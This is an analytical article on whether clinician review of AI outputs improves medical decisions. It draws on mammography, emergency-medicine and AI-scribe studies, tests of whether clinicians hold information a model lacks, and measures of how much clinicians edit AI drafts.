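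Even after review, the AI's reads were less accurate than the radiologists' unreviewed first reads. A hospital already using this AI as first reader, at this setting, would be right to keep the reviewer. Keeping the radiologist as first reader would have been more accurate still, but would take more of radiologists' time.

Sossavi and colleagues separate two effects of replacing a human first reader with the AI. The *total effect* includes changes in both the quality of the first read and how second readers respond to it. The odds of a correct final decision were 25% lower with the AI first (odds ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.97). The *controlled direct effect* isolates the second reader's response by holding constant whether the first read was right. By that measure, the odds were about twice as high with the AI first (odds ratio 2.14, 1.45 to 3.15). Second readers were better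 at correcting the AI's errors than their colleagues' errors, but the AI made so many more errors that the final decisions were still worse.

This does not necessarily mean that second readers examined the AI's reads more carefully, because some wrong reads are easier to correct than others. Second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms over large benign calcium deposits but 21% of those over benign masses. If a larger share of the AI's false alarms than of the radiologists' were easy to correct, that would explain part of the controlled direct effect. The randomised disclosure is better evidence about second readers' attitudes. They corrected a first-read error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the first read, and in 13.6% when they did not.

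Combining AI and human first reads, all 1,760 readings can be used to roughly estimate *c* and *h*. Second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first reads (48%) and changed 68 of 1,314 correct ones (5%) to wrong ones. These rates are approximate because the totals imply a lower first-read accuracy than the paper's separate figures for the AI and the radiologists. At these rates, the break-even error rate is around 10%. The AI was wrong in 26% of its reads, which explains why review helped even though it made some correct reads wrong.

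In 13 readings, the second reader dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked. Most of these cancers were small masses or subtle asymmetries. Telling the second reader who had made the first read seems to have made no difference, since seven of the dismissals happened with disclosure and six without.

The size of the gain also depends on the AI's threshold for flagging an area, which the researchers set to match the average sensitivity of the human first readers. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, leaving reviewers less to correct. Readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, which most programmes provide and which probably reduce false alarms. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI.

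### What happens across many studies

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments and found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. At least 20 of the experiments were medical, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Combinations did better than humans alone when the humans were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the humans.

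The medical studies that report all three arrangements show a related pattern. In the table, the Goh and Everett figures are scores on a grading scheme, and the others are shares of correct decisions.

| Study | What the clinician did | AI alone | Clinician alone | AI plus clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Consulted a chatbot | 92% | 74% | 76% |
| Everett and colleagues | Saw the AI's analysis, then answered | 87% | 75% | 85% |
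| Everett and colleagues | Answered, then saw the AI's analysis | 87% | 75% | 82% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Answered, then saw the AI's answer | 87.5% | 70.8% | 82.6% |
| Ziegner and colleagues | Read X-rays with AI | 87% | 88% | 90% |
| Sossavi and colleagues | Checked a finished AI read | 74.0% | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The combination was more accurate than both the clinician alone and the AI alone only in the fracture study, where those two were almost equally accurate. In every other comparison, its accuracy was between theirs. This would be expected if clinicians follow the AI part of the time and their own judgment the rest, but are not especially good at telling when to do which. The Strasbourg result differs from the split that Vaccaro and colleagues found, since the radiologists were more accurate than the AI and the combination was still less accurate than the radiologists. But the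 "clinician alone" figure there comes from the first readers, and the second readers may have been less accurate. Six rows from five studies are also too few to establish a rule.

Liu and colleagues' 2025 review, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare: 1 + 1 > 2?*, covered 52 studies, all from healthcare, and later writers have drawn different conclusions from it. Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, reports that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* summarises apparently the same review as finding that "weak" complementarity was common and "strong" complementarity rare. In a Medical Economics report, physicians and investors who argue for autonomous AI cite the review as finding that teams did not outperform the AI alone, or the better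 of the clinician and the AI.

These accounts are compatible, but they support different policies. Clinicians usually did better with AI than without it, and the review found no overall gain from adding a clinician to the AI. Finding no gain is weaker than finding harm. If clinician review neither helps nor hurts accuracy, a hospital could reasonably keep it for accountability or drop it to save clinicians' time. Dropping it would be a matter of patient safety only if it were shown to reduce accuracy.

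Qian reports that Liu and colleagues also found that teams did better when clinicians weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed work to the other. Sign-off is usually a hand-off of this kind, so an average over all kinds of teamwork may overstate how well sign-off works.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that most reported benefits from human-AI teams. This does not settle whether those teams are more accurate than the AI alone, because a team can count as beneficial if it only outperforms the clinician alone. The studies also defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

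### The argument for taking the clinician out

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already matches or exceeds physicians at taking histories, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows, and perhaps many, by 2030. They also argue that a physician who stays involved to correct such an AI will probably make its performance worse.

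Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, as Medical Economics notes. The organisations on the other side represent physicians, who also have an interest in the answer. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decision-making. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI assists the physician. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the association released a framework that keeps doctors central to care in the same week as the essay. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, told Owens that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine.

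The essay's argument has two steps. It cites a lot of evidence for one of them, that AI alone outperforms physicians alone, and less for the other. Expert physicians judged Google's AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system, better than physicians at drawing out simulated patients' complaints (97% favourable ratings against 50%). OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. As Medical Economics describes these comparisons, no physician reviewed the AI's output in any of them.

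The other step, that a physician's review of a superior AI makes its output worse, has much less support. The authors cite the two meta-analyses and the GPT-4 trial, which tested consultation rather than review. They also offer two explanations. The first is algorithm aversion, in which people distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. It appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. The second is that physicians who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it. Both are plausible ways for review to fail, since aversion would raise the harmful-change rate and lost skill would lower the correction rate, but neither establishes how large *c* and *h* are for a given tool.

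Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the authors exempt radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. The Strasbourg result is therefore not a counterexample to their argument, but it shows that the argument depends on the AI alone being better than physicians, which has to be established for each tool and threshold.

The essay's critics mostly attacked its evidence. Whyte objected that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that some did not support the thesis, as TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, thought medicine's long experience with quality improvement gave reason for caution. Prasad, another physician, was surprised that anyone would deny the central claim was possible. Robert Wachter of the University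 of California, San Francisco, went further and conceded that AI will often outperform doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote this concession in their reply to him, which Wachter (2026) published in full in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*.

### Who gathers the facts

Wachter's condition about curated facts matters because most of these studies meet it. The vignettes in the GPT-4 trial came with the history, physical examination and test results already written up. Goh and colleagues warned that clinicians had selected and summarised this information, and that the trial's results did not justify autonomous diagnosis. In a clinic, somebody has to notice which of the patient's remarks matter before an AI can reason about them.

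Wachter cited a 2026 Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople prompted it than when it received a clinical vignette. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that the laypeople were passing on someone else's case and garbled it. They argued that an intermediary might turn "the worst headache of my life" into "a bad headache", whereas a real patient would not. That is a fair criticism of the study's design, though real patients also leave out details they do not realise are important.

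The essay's stronger evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real urgent-care visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to those recommendations then saw the patient and made their own. The physicians' recommendations were worse on average than the AI's. Of the evidence the essay cites, this study is the closest to everyday practice, and it counts against the idea that AI does better than physicians only on prepared cases.

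It still doesn't test sign-off, because having access to a recommendation is not the same as reading it and deciding whether to approve it. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* lists further limits of what appears to be the same study. The visits were online and for simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary. In 21% of cases, the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation. The physicians who judged which recommendations were right were not blinded, so they could have favoured one side.

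Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview rougher material than a vignette, the triage notes of 76 real emergency patients in Boston. It reached the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that two attending physicians did so in 55% and 50%. The study compared AI alone with clinicians alone, so it didn't test whether clinician review improves accuracy. The AI also relied on notes written by a person who had examined the patient.

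The Spanish simulation shows that "AI alone" can be hard to define. The assistant had no vignette to read and worked from the conversation as it unfolded, with the physician asking the questions. Without the physician, the AI would have had no conversation to analyse and could not have produced the same output. Its diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those of unassisted physicians. GPT-4's lead in the vignette trial was much more decisive, but the comparison is loose because the models, cases and scoring all differed. A hospital estimating the value of sign-off has to separate the clinician's work in gathering the facts from the final check.

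### Which cases a study includes

Researchers often enrich their case sets with disease so that they don't need thousands of healthy patients to find a few sick ones. In the Strasbourg study, the AI flagged a little over two breasts for every cancer it found. At the 0.6% prevalence in ordinary screening, its sensitivity and specificity imply about 57 flags for every cancer found, so a second reader would dismiss dozens of false alarms for each true one. Sossavi and colleagues weighted their accuracy figures to the lower prevalence, but weighting cannot show how readers would behave after a month of such work. They warn that enrichment may have made the readers more vigilant and inflated their correction rates.

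Including more difficult cases in a study can also change the answer. Goh and colleagues left out simple cases, and the Spanish researchers deliberately chose hard ones. In the hardest quarter of the Spanish consultations, physicians were 44 percentage points more accurate with AI than without it. In the easiest quarter, they were 8 points less accurate with it. Both figures are probably exaggerated, because the researchers ranked the cases by how well unassisted physicians did on them in the same trial. A case on which those physicians happened to do badly would count as hard and then appear to benefit from AI. If the pattern is even partly real, a clinic that sees mostly straightforward cases would gain much less from AI than the trial's average suggests.

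### Which AI the study used

The GPT-4 trial took place in 2023, and OpenAI has replaced that model several times since. Emanuel and colleagues dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear AI advantage, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But epocrates points out that the models in their preferred studies, including GPT-4, o1-preview and o3, also have successors. The meta-analysis of 106 experiments is dated too, having appeared in 2024, the year the first reasoning models came out.

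Newer models probably strengthen the first step of their argument. The second step is harder to judge, because *c* and *h* may both fall as an AI improves, and old experiments cannot show which drop would matter more. A hospital that replaces its model therefore needs to measure both rates again.

### Averages and the cases where review helps

A study can find that review lowers accuracy overall even if it raises accuracy in some cases. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised chest X-ray study of 227 radiologists. The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking images with disease above images without it. Errors fell by 10 percentage points when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident. The researchers therefore proposed using the confidence of both the radiologist and the AI to decide when to show the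 AI's reading. They were studying when a radiologist should consult the AI, but the same approach could determine when an AI output needs a clinician's review.

The reviewer in the earlier example corrects 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct outputs. Suppose the AI marks 200 of every 1,000 outputs as uncertain and gets 25% of those wrong, but only 2% of the other 800.

| Outputs | AI errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Net change |
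|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 confident | 16 | 6.4 | 23.5 | −17.1 |
| 200 uncertain | 50 | 20 | 4.5 | +15.5 |
| All 1,000 | 66 | 26.4 | 28 | −1.6 |

Reviewing every output is very slightly worse than reviewing none. Reviewing only the uncertain outputs adds about 1.6 percentage points of accuracy and takes a fifth of the work. A trial that reported only the bottom row would suggest that clinician review adds no value.

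This works only if the AI's confidence separates its good outputs from its bad ones. If the 66 errors were spread evenly over all 1,000 outputs, reviewing the "uncertain" 200 would change almost nothing. The confident group also needs occasional checks, because confident errors would otherwise go unnoticed. The urgent-care AI already divided the work in a similar way, making no recommendation in a fifth of cases and leaving those to the physician. Its advantage over physicians in the remaining visits therefore doesn't show how it would have done on the cases it left to them, where a clinician was probably most useful.

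## Does the clinician know something the AI does not?

An AI can be more accurate than a clinician and still lack information that the clinician has. When a patient has bleeding in the stomach or bowel, an emergency physician must decide whether to admit them or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score for such patients, does not account for blood thinners, which can make severe bleeding more likely. The patient's record may not mention them either, but the physician can ask. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and presents a way to test whether physicians use such information.

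They illustrate the problem with a simple model in which a patient's outcome is the sum of a recorded factor *X*, an unrecorded factor *U* and chance. An algorithm uses only *X* but weights it precisely. The clinician sees both factors but registers only whether each is high or low, and is somewhat inconsistent. The algorithm's predictions can then be much more accurate than the clinician's, even though the clinician's contain information about *U* that no analysis of *X* could supply. Another clinician who ignored *U* might be just as inaccurate and contribute nothing, so comparing accuracy cannot distinguish the two clinicians.

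### Testing for information by swapping decisions

The test, called ExpertTest, starts from the null hypothesis that the clinician adds nothing. Formally, given the inputs *X*, the clinician's decision *Ŷ* and the patient's outcome *Y* are independent:

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

For anyone who already has the inputs, learning what the clinician decided would then be no further help in predicting the outcome.

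Patients with identical inputs make this testable, because an algorithm that uses only those inputs must treat them alike. Suppose physicians admitted one such patient and discharged another, and only the admitted patient turned out to need urgent treatment. That could be luck. If physicians make the right choice in pair after pair, however, they must be drawing on something outside the inputs. The procedure has four steps:

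1. Sort the patients into pairs whose inputs are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, leaving the inputs and outcomes where they were.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled set of decisions.
4. Repeat this many times and work out how often the shuffled decisions do better than the real ones, counting each tie as half.

The share from the last step is the p-value, roughly the probability that the clinicians would have done this well by luck alone. If the clinicians have no extra information, a swap is as likely to remove errors as to create them, so the real decisions should look like any other shuffle. If almost every shuffle does worse than the real decisions, the null hypothesis is hard to maintain.

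Pairs that are only nearly identical weaken the test, since clinicians may have treated the two patients differently because of their recorded differences. Alur and colleagues derive a limit on how many extra false positives this can cause. The limit is zero when every pair matches exactly, and it rises with the number of pairs and the gap between the patients in each pair.

With exact matches, a low p-value is evidence that no algorithm limited to the same inputs as the hospital's, however sophisticated, could capture everything in the clinicians' decisions.

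### Emergency physicians and the bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The Glasgow-Blatchford score runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine inputs: blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and sex. The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome, which they defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital with bleeding within 30 days of being sent home.

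| Decision rule | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting only patients with scores above 7 is far more accurate than the physicians were, but much less safe. About 42% of the patients had an adverse outcome. In every 1,000 patients, the rule would send home about 113 who went on to have an adverse outcome, while the physicians sent home about four. The rule would also avoid about 350 unnecessary admissions. It is worse than the physicians if wrongly sending a patient home does more than about three times as much harm as admitting one unnecessarily.

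A cut-off of 0 gives a fairer comparison, because the score then detects 99% of adverse outcomes, as the physicians did. At that cut-off, the physicians were slightly better at identifying patients who could go home. However, guidelines allow discharge at a score of 0 or 1, and with a cut-off of 1 the score's sensitivity is one percentage point lower than the physicians' and its specificity is nine points higher. On these figures, the score and the physicians perform similarly.

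The swapping test gave a much clearer result. Of the 500 pairs with identical inputs, only 23 could affect it, because a swap changes the number of errors only if the physicians admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. In 21 of those 23 pairs, the physicians had admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome, so swapping would increase the number of errors. In the other two, swapping would reduce it.

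| Pairs | Swaps that worsen the decisions | Swaps that improve them | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

All the pairs matched exactly except in the last row, where 265 did not.

The 100-pair case is small enough to work by hand. Ninety-four of the swaps change nothing, which leaves six coin tosses with 2⁶ = 64 equally likely results. The shuffled decisions beat the real ones only if the improving swap happens and none of the five worsening swaps does, which is one result out of the 64. They tie with the real ones if none of the six swaps happens (one result), or if the improving swap happens along with exactly one worsening swap (five results). Counting the six ties as half each gives

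(1 + 6/2)/64 = 4/64 = 0.0625.

The paper's figure is 0.061 because the researchers used 1,000 random shuffles instead of counting every possibility. Counting every possibility for 500 pairs gives about 2 in 100,000, which is far too small to measure with 1,000 shuffles.

The 100-pair result falls just short of the usual 0.05 significance threshold, even though it comes from the same physicians as the others. A small hospital running this test could easily fail to detect information that its clinicians do have. That failure would not prove that their judgment is redundant.

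Weighting the two kinds of error differently would not change the result, because every worsening swap creates one missed patient and one unnecessary admission.

The test shows that the physicians had extra information, but not that they had a lot of it. Even in the largest run, only 70 of 1,808 pairs were informative, partly because the physicians admitted 86% of patients and so treated most pairs alike. The test also doesn't identify the information. If most of it concerned blood thinners, the hospital could add them to the score as a tenth input, and the physicians' advantage would shrink.

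### Finding the patients for whom it matters

A hospital with limited physician time would want to know which decisions benefit from a physician's judgment. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) studies this question with the same patients. Matching patients on identical inputs is too strict here because the 2,893 patients in the training set had 669 different combinations of inputs, and most combinations covered only a handful of people. Pooling the combinations can reveal an average effect, but few include enough patients to study separately.

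The researchers therefore looked for patients who are *algorithmically indistinguishable*, meaning that a whole class of models cannot tell them apart. The class consists of the models that a hospital could realistically use. A group of patients *S* is indistinguishable to that class if, for every model *f* in it,

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ α,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities move together, and α is a small tolerance. Patients in the group may have different inputs, but none of the models can use those differences to predict who will do badly. If the physicians' decisions are nevertheless related to the outcomes within the group, they contain something that the whole class of models misses.

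For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues chose the class of all decision trees with up to three levels of questions, which could use the nine inputs and the score. This produced seven groups, ordered by predicted risk. In 724 patients held back for testing, the physicians' decisions still carried information about outcomes within these groups, though not equally in all of them. The physicians had admitted everyone in the highest-risk group, so their decisions did not distinguish between patients there.

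One way to use the physicians' judgment is to fit a separate linear model in each group, with the physician's decision as the only input. If the decision and the outcome have covariance *C* in a group, this reduces the mean squared error by *C*² divided by the variance of the decision. The variance of a yes-or-no decision is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4*C*². Where the covariance is zero, the decision does not affect the prediction.

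The physicians had information that the models lacked, but adding their decisions improved the predictions only slightly. Across all the test patients, the mean squared error fell from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Using the physician's judgment selectively looks more promising. In each of the seven patient groups, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or follow the physician, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy follows the physician in only one group and automates 86% of decisions. It would needlessly admit 53.6% of the patients who had no adverse outcome, compared with 77.0% under the physicians alone. But its sensitivity is 97.4%, and Alur and colleagues caution that guidelines call for at least 99% from an algorithm used this way. A more conservative policy automates only the highest-risk group and admits everyone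 in it. This matches the physicians' performance exactly because they had admitted all those patients.

These figures may overstate how well the best policies perform, because the researchers compared all 2,187 on the same 724 patients. A hospital would need to test its chosen policy on new patients before relying on it.

### Adding information from the same image

Clinicians may also add something when they see no more than the AI does. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) applied indistinguishability to 500 chest X-rays that eight AI models and three radiologists had checked for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The radiologists had only the X-rays, and overall they did about as well as the models. But all eight models found atelectasis in 148 of the images, so their answers could not separate the images in that group that showed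 the condition from those that did not. Of the images in the group that did not show it, the three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19%.

They also cleared some that did. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 images showed atelectasis and 42 did not. Replacing the models' answers with each radiologist's would have had these effects:

| Radiologist | False alarms corrected | True cases dismissed | Net change in correct answers |
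|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| Second | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| Third | 8 | 7 | +1 |

In this group, the first radiologist would have had a correction rate of 43% and a harmful-change rate of 16%, and the corrections and harmful changes would have almost exactly cancelled out. A reading can therefore be informative without being good enough to overrule the AI. It might be more useful as a reason to order another test or ask for another opinion.

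The reference standard was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of the apparent information may reflect a way of reading X-rays that radiologists share and the models had not learned. Alur and colleagues found similar patterns for two of four other conditions, but the sample was too small to tell for the remaining two.

### How much is the information worth?

Decision theory offers a way to put a number on the clinician's contribution. The value of some information, *v*, is the amount by which the best possible use of it reduces expected loss, compared with deciding without any information. Let *A* stand for the AI's output and *H* for what the clinician knows. The marginal value of the clinician's information is then the value of both together minus the value of the AI's output on its own:

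*v*(*H* | *A*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*A*)

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) defines this quantity for the human decisions that accompany an AI's predictions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* defines the reverse, the value an AI adds to what a person already knows.

Two sources that are almost useless separately can be valuable together. In an example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%.

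Among a million people, the AI would flag 700 who are ill and 9,990 who are not. If a physician reviewed those flags, they would confirm 490 who are ill and about 100 who are not. A physician whose suspicion alone would never justify treatment can therefore make the AI's flags usable, but would miss 210 of the ill people the AI flagged. This works only if the two make their mistakes independently. If both judge the same X-ray in much the same way, the physician's agreement adds little.

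Complementarity in this sense is a property of the information. It exists whenever the clinician's and the AI's information together would support better decisions than either alone, even if the clinician and the AI together perform worse in practice than the AI by itself.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, estimated how much radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays add to AI predictions, and how much the predictions add to the reports. They trained five image models to predict the results of two blood tests used to detect heart problems. Combining the reports with each model's predictions improved on the best use of either alone. Because the outcome was a blood test, shared habits among radiologists cannot explain this result as they might in the atelectasis study.

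However, a trained algorithm extracted the information from those reports. A full report also contains much more information than a signature. If a radiologist only approves an AI's reading, whatever else they noticed is lost unless they write it down.

### From having information to using it at sign-off

The marginal value assumes that somebody makes ideal use of both sources. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* subtracts a penalty for imperfect use, and the same reasoning applies to review:

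gain from review = *v*(*H* | *A*) − loss from imperfect use

Review makes decisions worse when the loss exceeds the value of the clinician's information. One possible cause is correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when both rest on the same evidence. For example, a physician may suspect severe bleeding because of a low haemoglobin result, and the AI may flag the patient for the same reason. If the physician takes the flag as separate confirmation, they count one blood test twice.

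People can lose much of the information in an AI's predictions when they make the final judgment. Guo and colleagues analysed an existing non-medical experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, while people's judgments without AI contained about 15%. People's final judgments after seeing the AI's predictions contained only about 30%.

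The emergency physicians in the bleeding study made their own decisions rather than reviewing an AI's, so anything they learned from a patient could directly affect whether they admitted that patient. A physician who reviews an AI's recommendation to discharge must recognise that the patient's blood thinners matter, decide that the recommendation is wrong and take the trouble to change it.

A hospital could run the same test on sign-off by pairing patients with the same AI output and swapping the clinicians' final decisions. Alur and colleagues did something similar by pairing patients on their Glasgow-Blatchford score alone instead of its nine inputs. Among 500 pairs, 21 swaps worsened the physicians' decisions and three improved them. If clinicians approved whatever the AI recommended, both patients in every pair would get the same decision, so every shuffle would tie with the real decisions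 and the p-value would be 0.5.

### When the AI can read more of the record

A physician can also easily have information that nine inputs leave out. The bleeding result applies to any algorithm limited to those inputs, but a model that reads the full record might find the blood thinners in a medication list or an old clinic letter. The physician's remaining advantage would be information that was never recorded, such as how ill the patient looks or what they say when asked.

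*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* divides evidence into what an AI can access and what it cannot. A better model uses more of the accessible evidence in the same data, while new sensors or new kinds of data make more evidence accessible. For example, an AI scribe that records consultations could make some of the bedside conversation available to a risk model. The physicians' success against a nine-input score therefore doesn't guarantee that they would add anything to such a model.

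Repeating the test with richer inputs is difficult because hardly any two patients match once the inputs include scans and pages of notes. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their pairing method does not work well with so many inputs. Pairing patients by the AI's output avoids this problem, but it can show only that clinicians add something to this AI. A better model with access to the same record might still make their contribution redundant.

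### When the decision changes the outcome

ExpertTest also assumes that the clinician's decision does not affect the outcome, which is often untrue in medicine. If admitting a patient prevents a death, the admission can look like a mistake, which would hide the physician's skill. The opposite bias is also possible. Admitted patients may be more likely to have a procedure simply because a specialist is available, and the procedure makes the admission look justified.

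The bleeding study reduces both problems without removing them. Because Alur and colleagues counted an urgent procedure as an adverse outcome, a patient whom doctors treated successfully still counted as a correct admission. A specialist usually decided on the procedure, so the emergency physician was not confirming their own prediction. The researchers could also see whether discharged patients returned to the same hospital system, which limits the selective labels problem. But if a patient started bleeding again and went elsewhere, the discharge would count as correct.

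Such errors would overturn the result only if they were common. In the 500-pair test, the p-value would rise above 0.05 only if at least 14 of the 21 pairs in the physicians' favour dropped out.

The assumption is safer for reading images, because a radiologist's opinion does not change whether a lung has already collapsed. It is much less safe for sepsis alerts, because a physician who accepts a correct alert and starts treatment is trying to prevent the outcome that would have shown the alert was correct.

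## What does the amount of editing show?

A visit note or a reply to a patient seldom leads to a single outcome that could prove it right or wrong. But software can easily compare the AI's draft with the version the clinician signed, so several studies have used the amount of editing as a sign of how good the drafts were, or of how much work they left for clinicians.

### Ways to count a change

The usual measure of edit distance is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Long texts offer more to change, so researchers often divide by length:

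normalised distance = number of edits / number of characters in the longer text

Deleting "not " from "Do not stop warfarin", an instruction about a blood thinner, reverses the instruction. The deletion removes four of the 20 characters, counting the space, so the normalised distance is 20%. In a note of 1,200 characters, the same deletion changes 0.3% of the text. Harmless edits can produce much higher distances. In one edit that Guo and colleagues studied, a clinician replaced "she's doing okay" with "patient reports stable condition", which changes more than half of the characters but very little of the meaning.

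Some vendors count words instead. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the pilot at the University of California, Davis, gives one vendor's formula:

share retained = 1 − (words added, deleted or substituted / words in the final note)

The researchers used this to calculate the share of words changed. Dividing by the length of the final note gives odd results. A physician who adds 100 words to a 200-word draft has "changed" 33% of it, even if all of the AI's words remain. A physician who cuts a 300-word draft to 100 words has changed 200%, whereas dividing by the length of the longer text would give 67%.

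Two ways of counting edited words can give very different results. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a Melbourne study, physicians deleted 2,274 of the AI's 44,589 words and added 18,140 of their own. About 95% of the AI's words survived, but the share changed would be about a third under the vendor's formula. Both figures are approximate because the paper's totals are inconsistent. The draft words plus additions minus deletions come to about 60,500, but the paper gives 54,140 for the final notes.

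Other measures are meant to capture changes in meaning. For *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, researchers at New York University used a language model to convert each summary of a hospital stay into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts about similar things get similar embeddings. They defined semantic change as one minus the similarity between the embeddings of the original and edited text. Residents' edits to the AI-drafted summaries measured 31.5% by normalised Levenshtein distance, but the semantic change averaged only 2.4%.

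An embedding of a whole document mainly reflects its subject, so the similarity scores don't establish that the residents mostly changed the wording. In the researchers' illustration, a note about pneumonia is more similar to one about influenza than to one about a knee replacement. A summary with a corrected dose is still about the same illness, so its score may hardly change. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet validated how much semantic change is clinically significant.

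### How much clinicians change

In the Davis pilot, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe in July and August 2024. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply its retention figure for only 960 individual notes, 97% of them from family practice or internal medicine. The median share of words changed was 9.0%, and physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

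That spread could reflect differences in patients, specialties, writing habits or care in checking. The pilot results hint that draft quality was not the main cause. Ear, nose and throat surgeons gave all 26 drafts they assessed the top safety score, but the median share of words changed in 21 notes from their specialty was 34.4%. Family physicians changed a median of 8.3% and gave some of their drafts much lower scores. This evidence is weak because only three surgeons took part, and the notes they assessed were not necessarily the ones with editing figures.

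The primary outcome in the New York study was the percentage edited. Ten residents had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve a summary of the stay, without knowing whether an AI or the patient's own physicians had written it. They edited 31.5% of the AI-drafted summaries and 44.8% of the physician-drafted ones. The researchers inferred that the AI-drafted summaries were of higher quality.

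Attending physicians found no significant difference in overall quality between the edited versions. But the AI-drafted summaries, which the residents had edited less, still contained slightly more fabricated content. Hurried readers may see fewer reasons to stop when a summary is fluent and complete, and the researchers list automation bias as one possible explanation. The three-minute limit also restricted how much the residents could change.

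In Melbourne, the physicians mainly added text, and the median number of words they deleted from a note was zero. Of their 872 additions, 722 (83%) contained information already in the transcript, so the physicians were mostly restoring what the AI had left out. The other 150 contained information that was not in the transcript, which is closer to the private information that ExpertTest is used to detect. A total count of added words does not separate these two kinds of addition. The split is uncertain because the researchers used a language model to match additions to transcripts, and some transcripts included the physician's own dictation.

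### Estimating edits that nobody made

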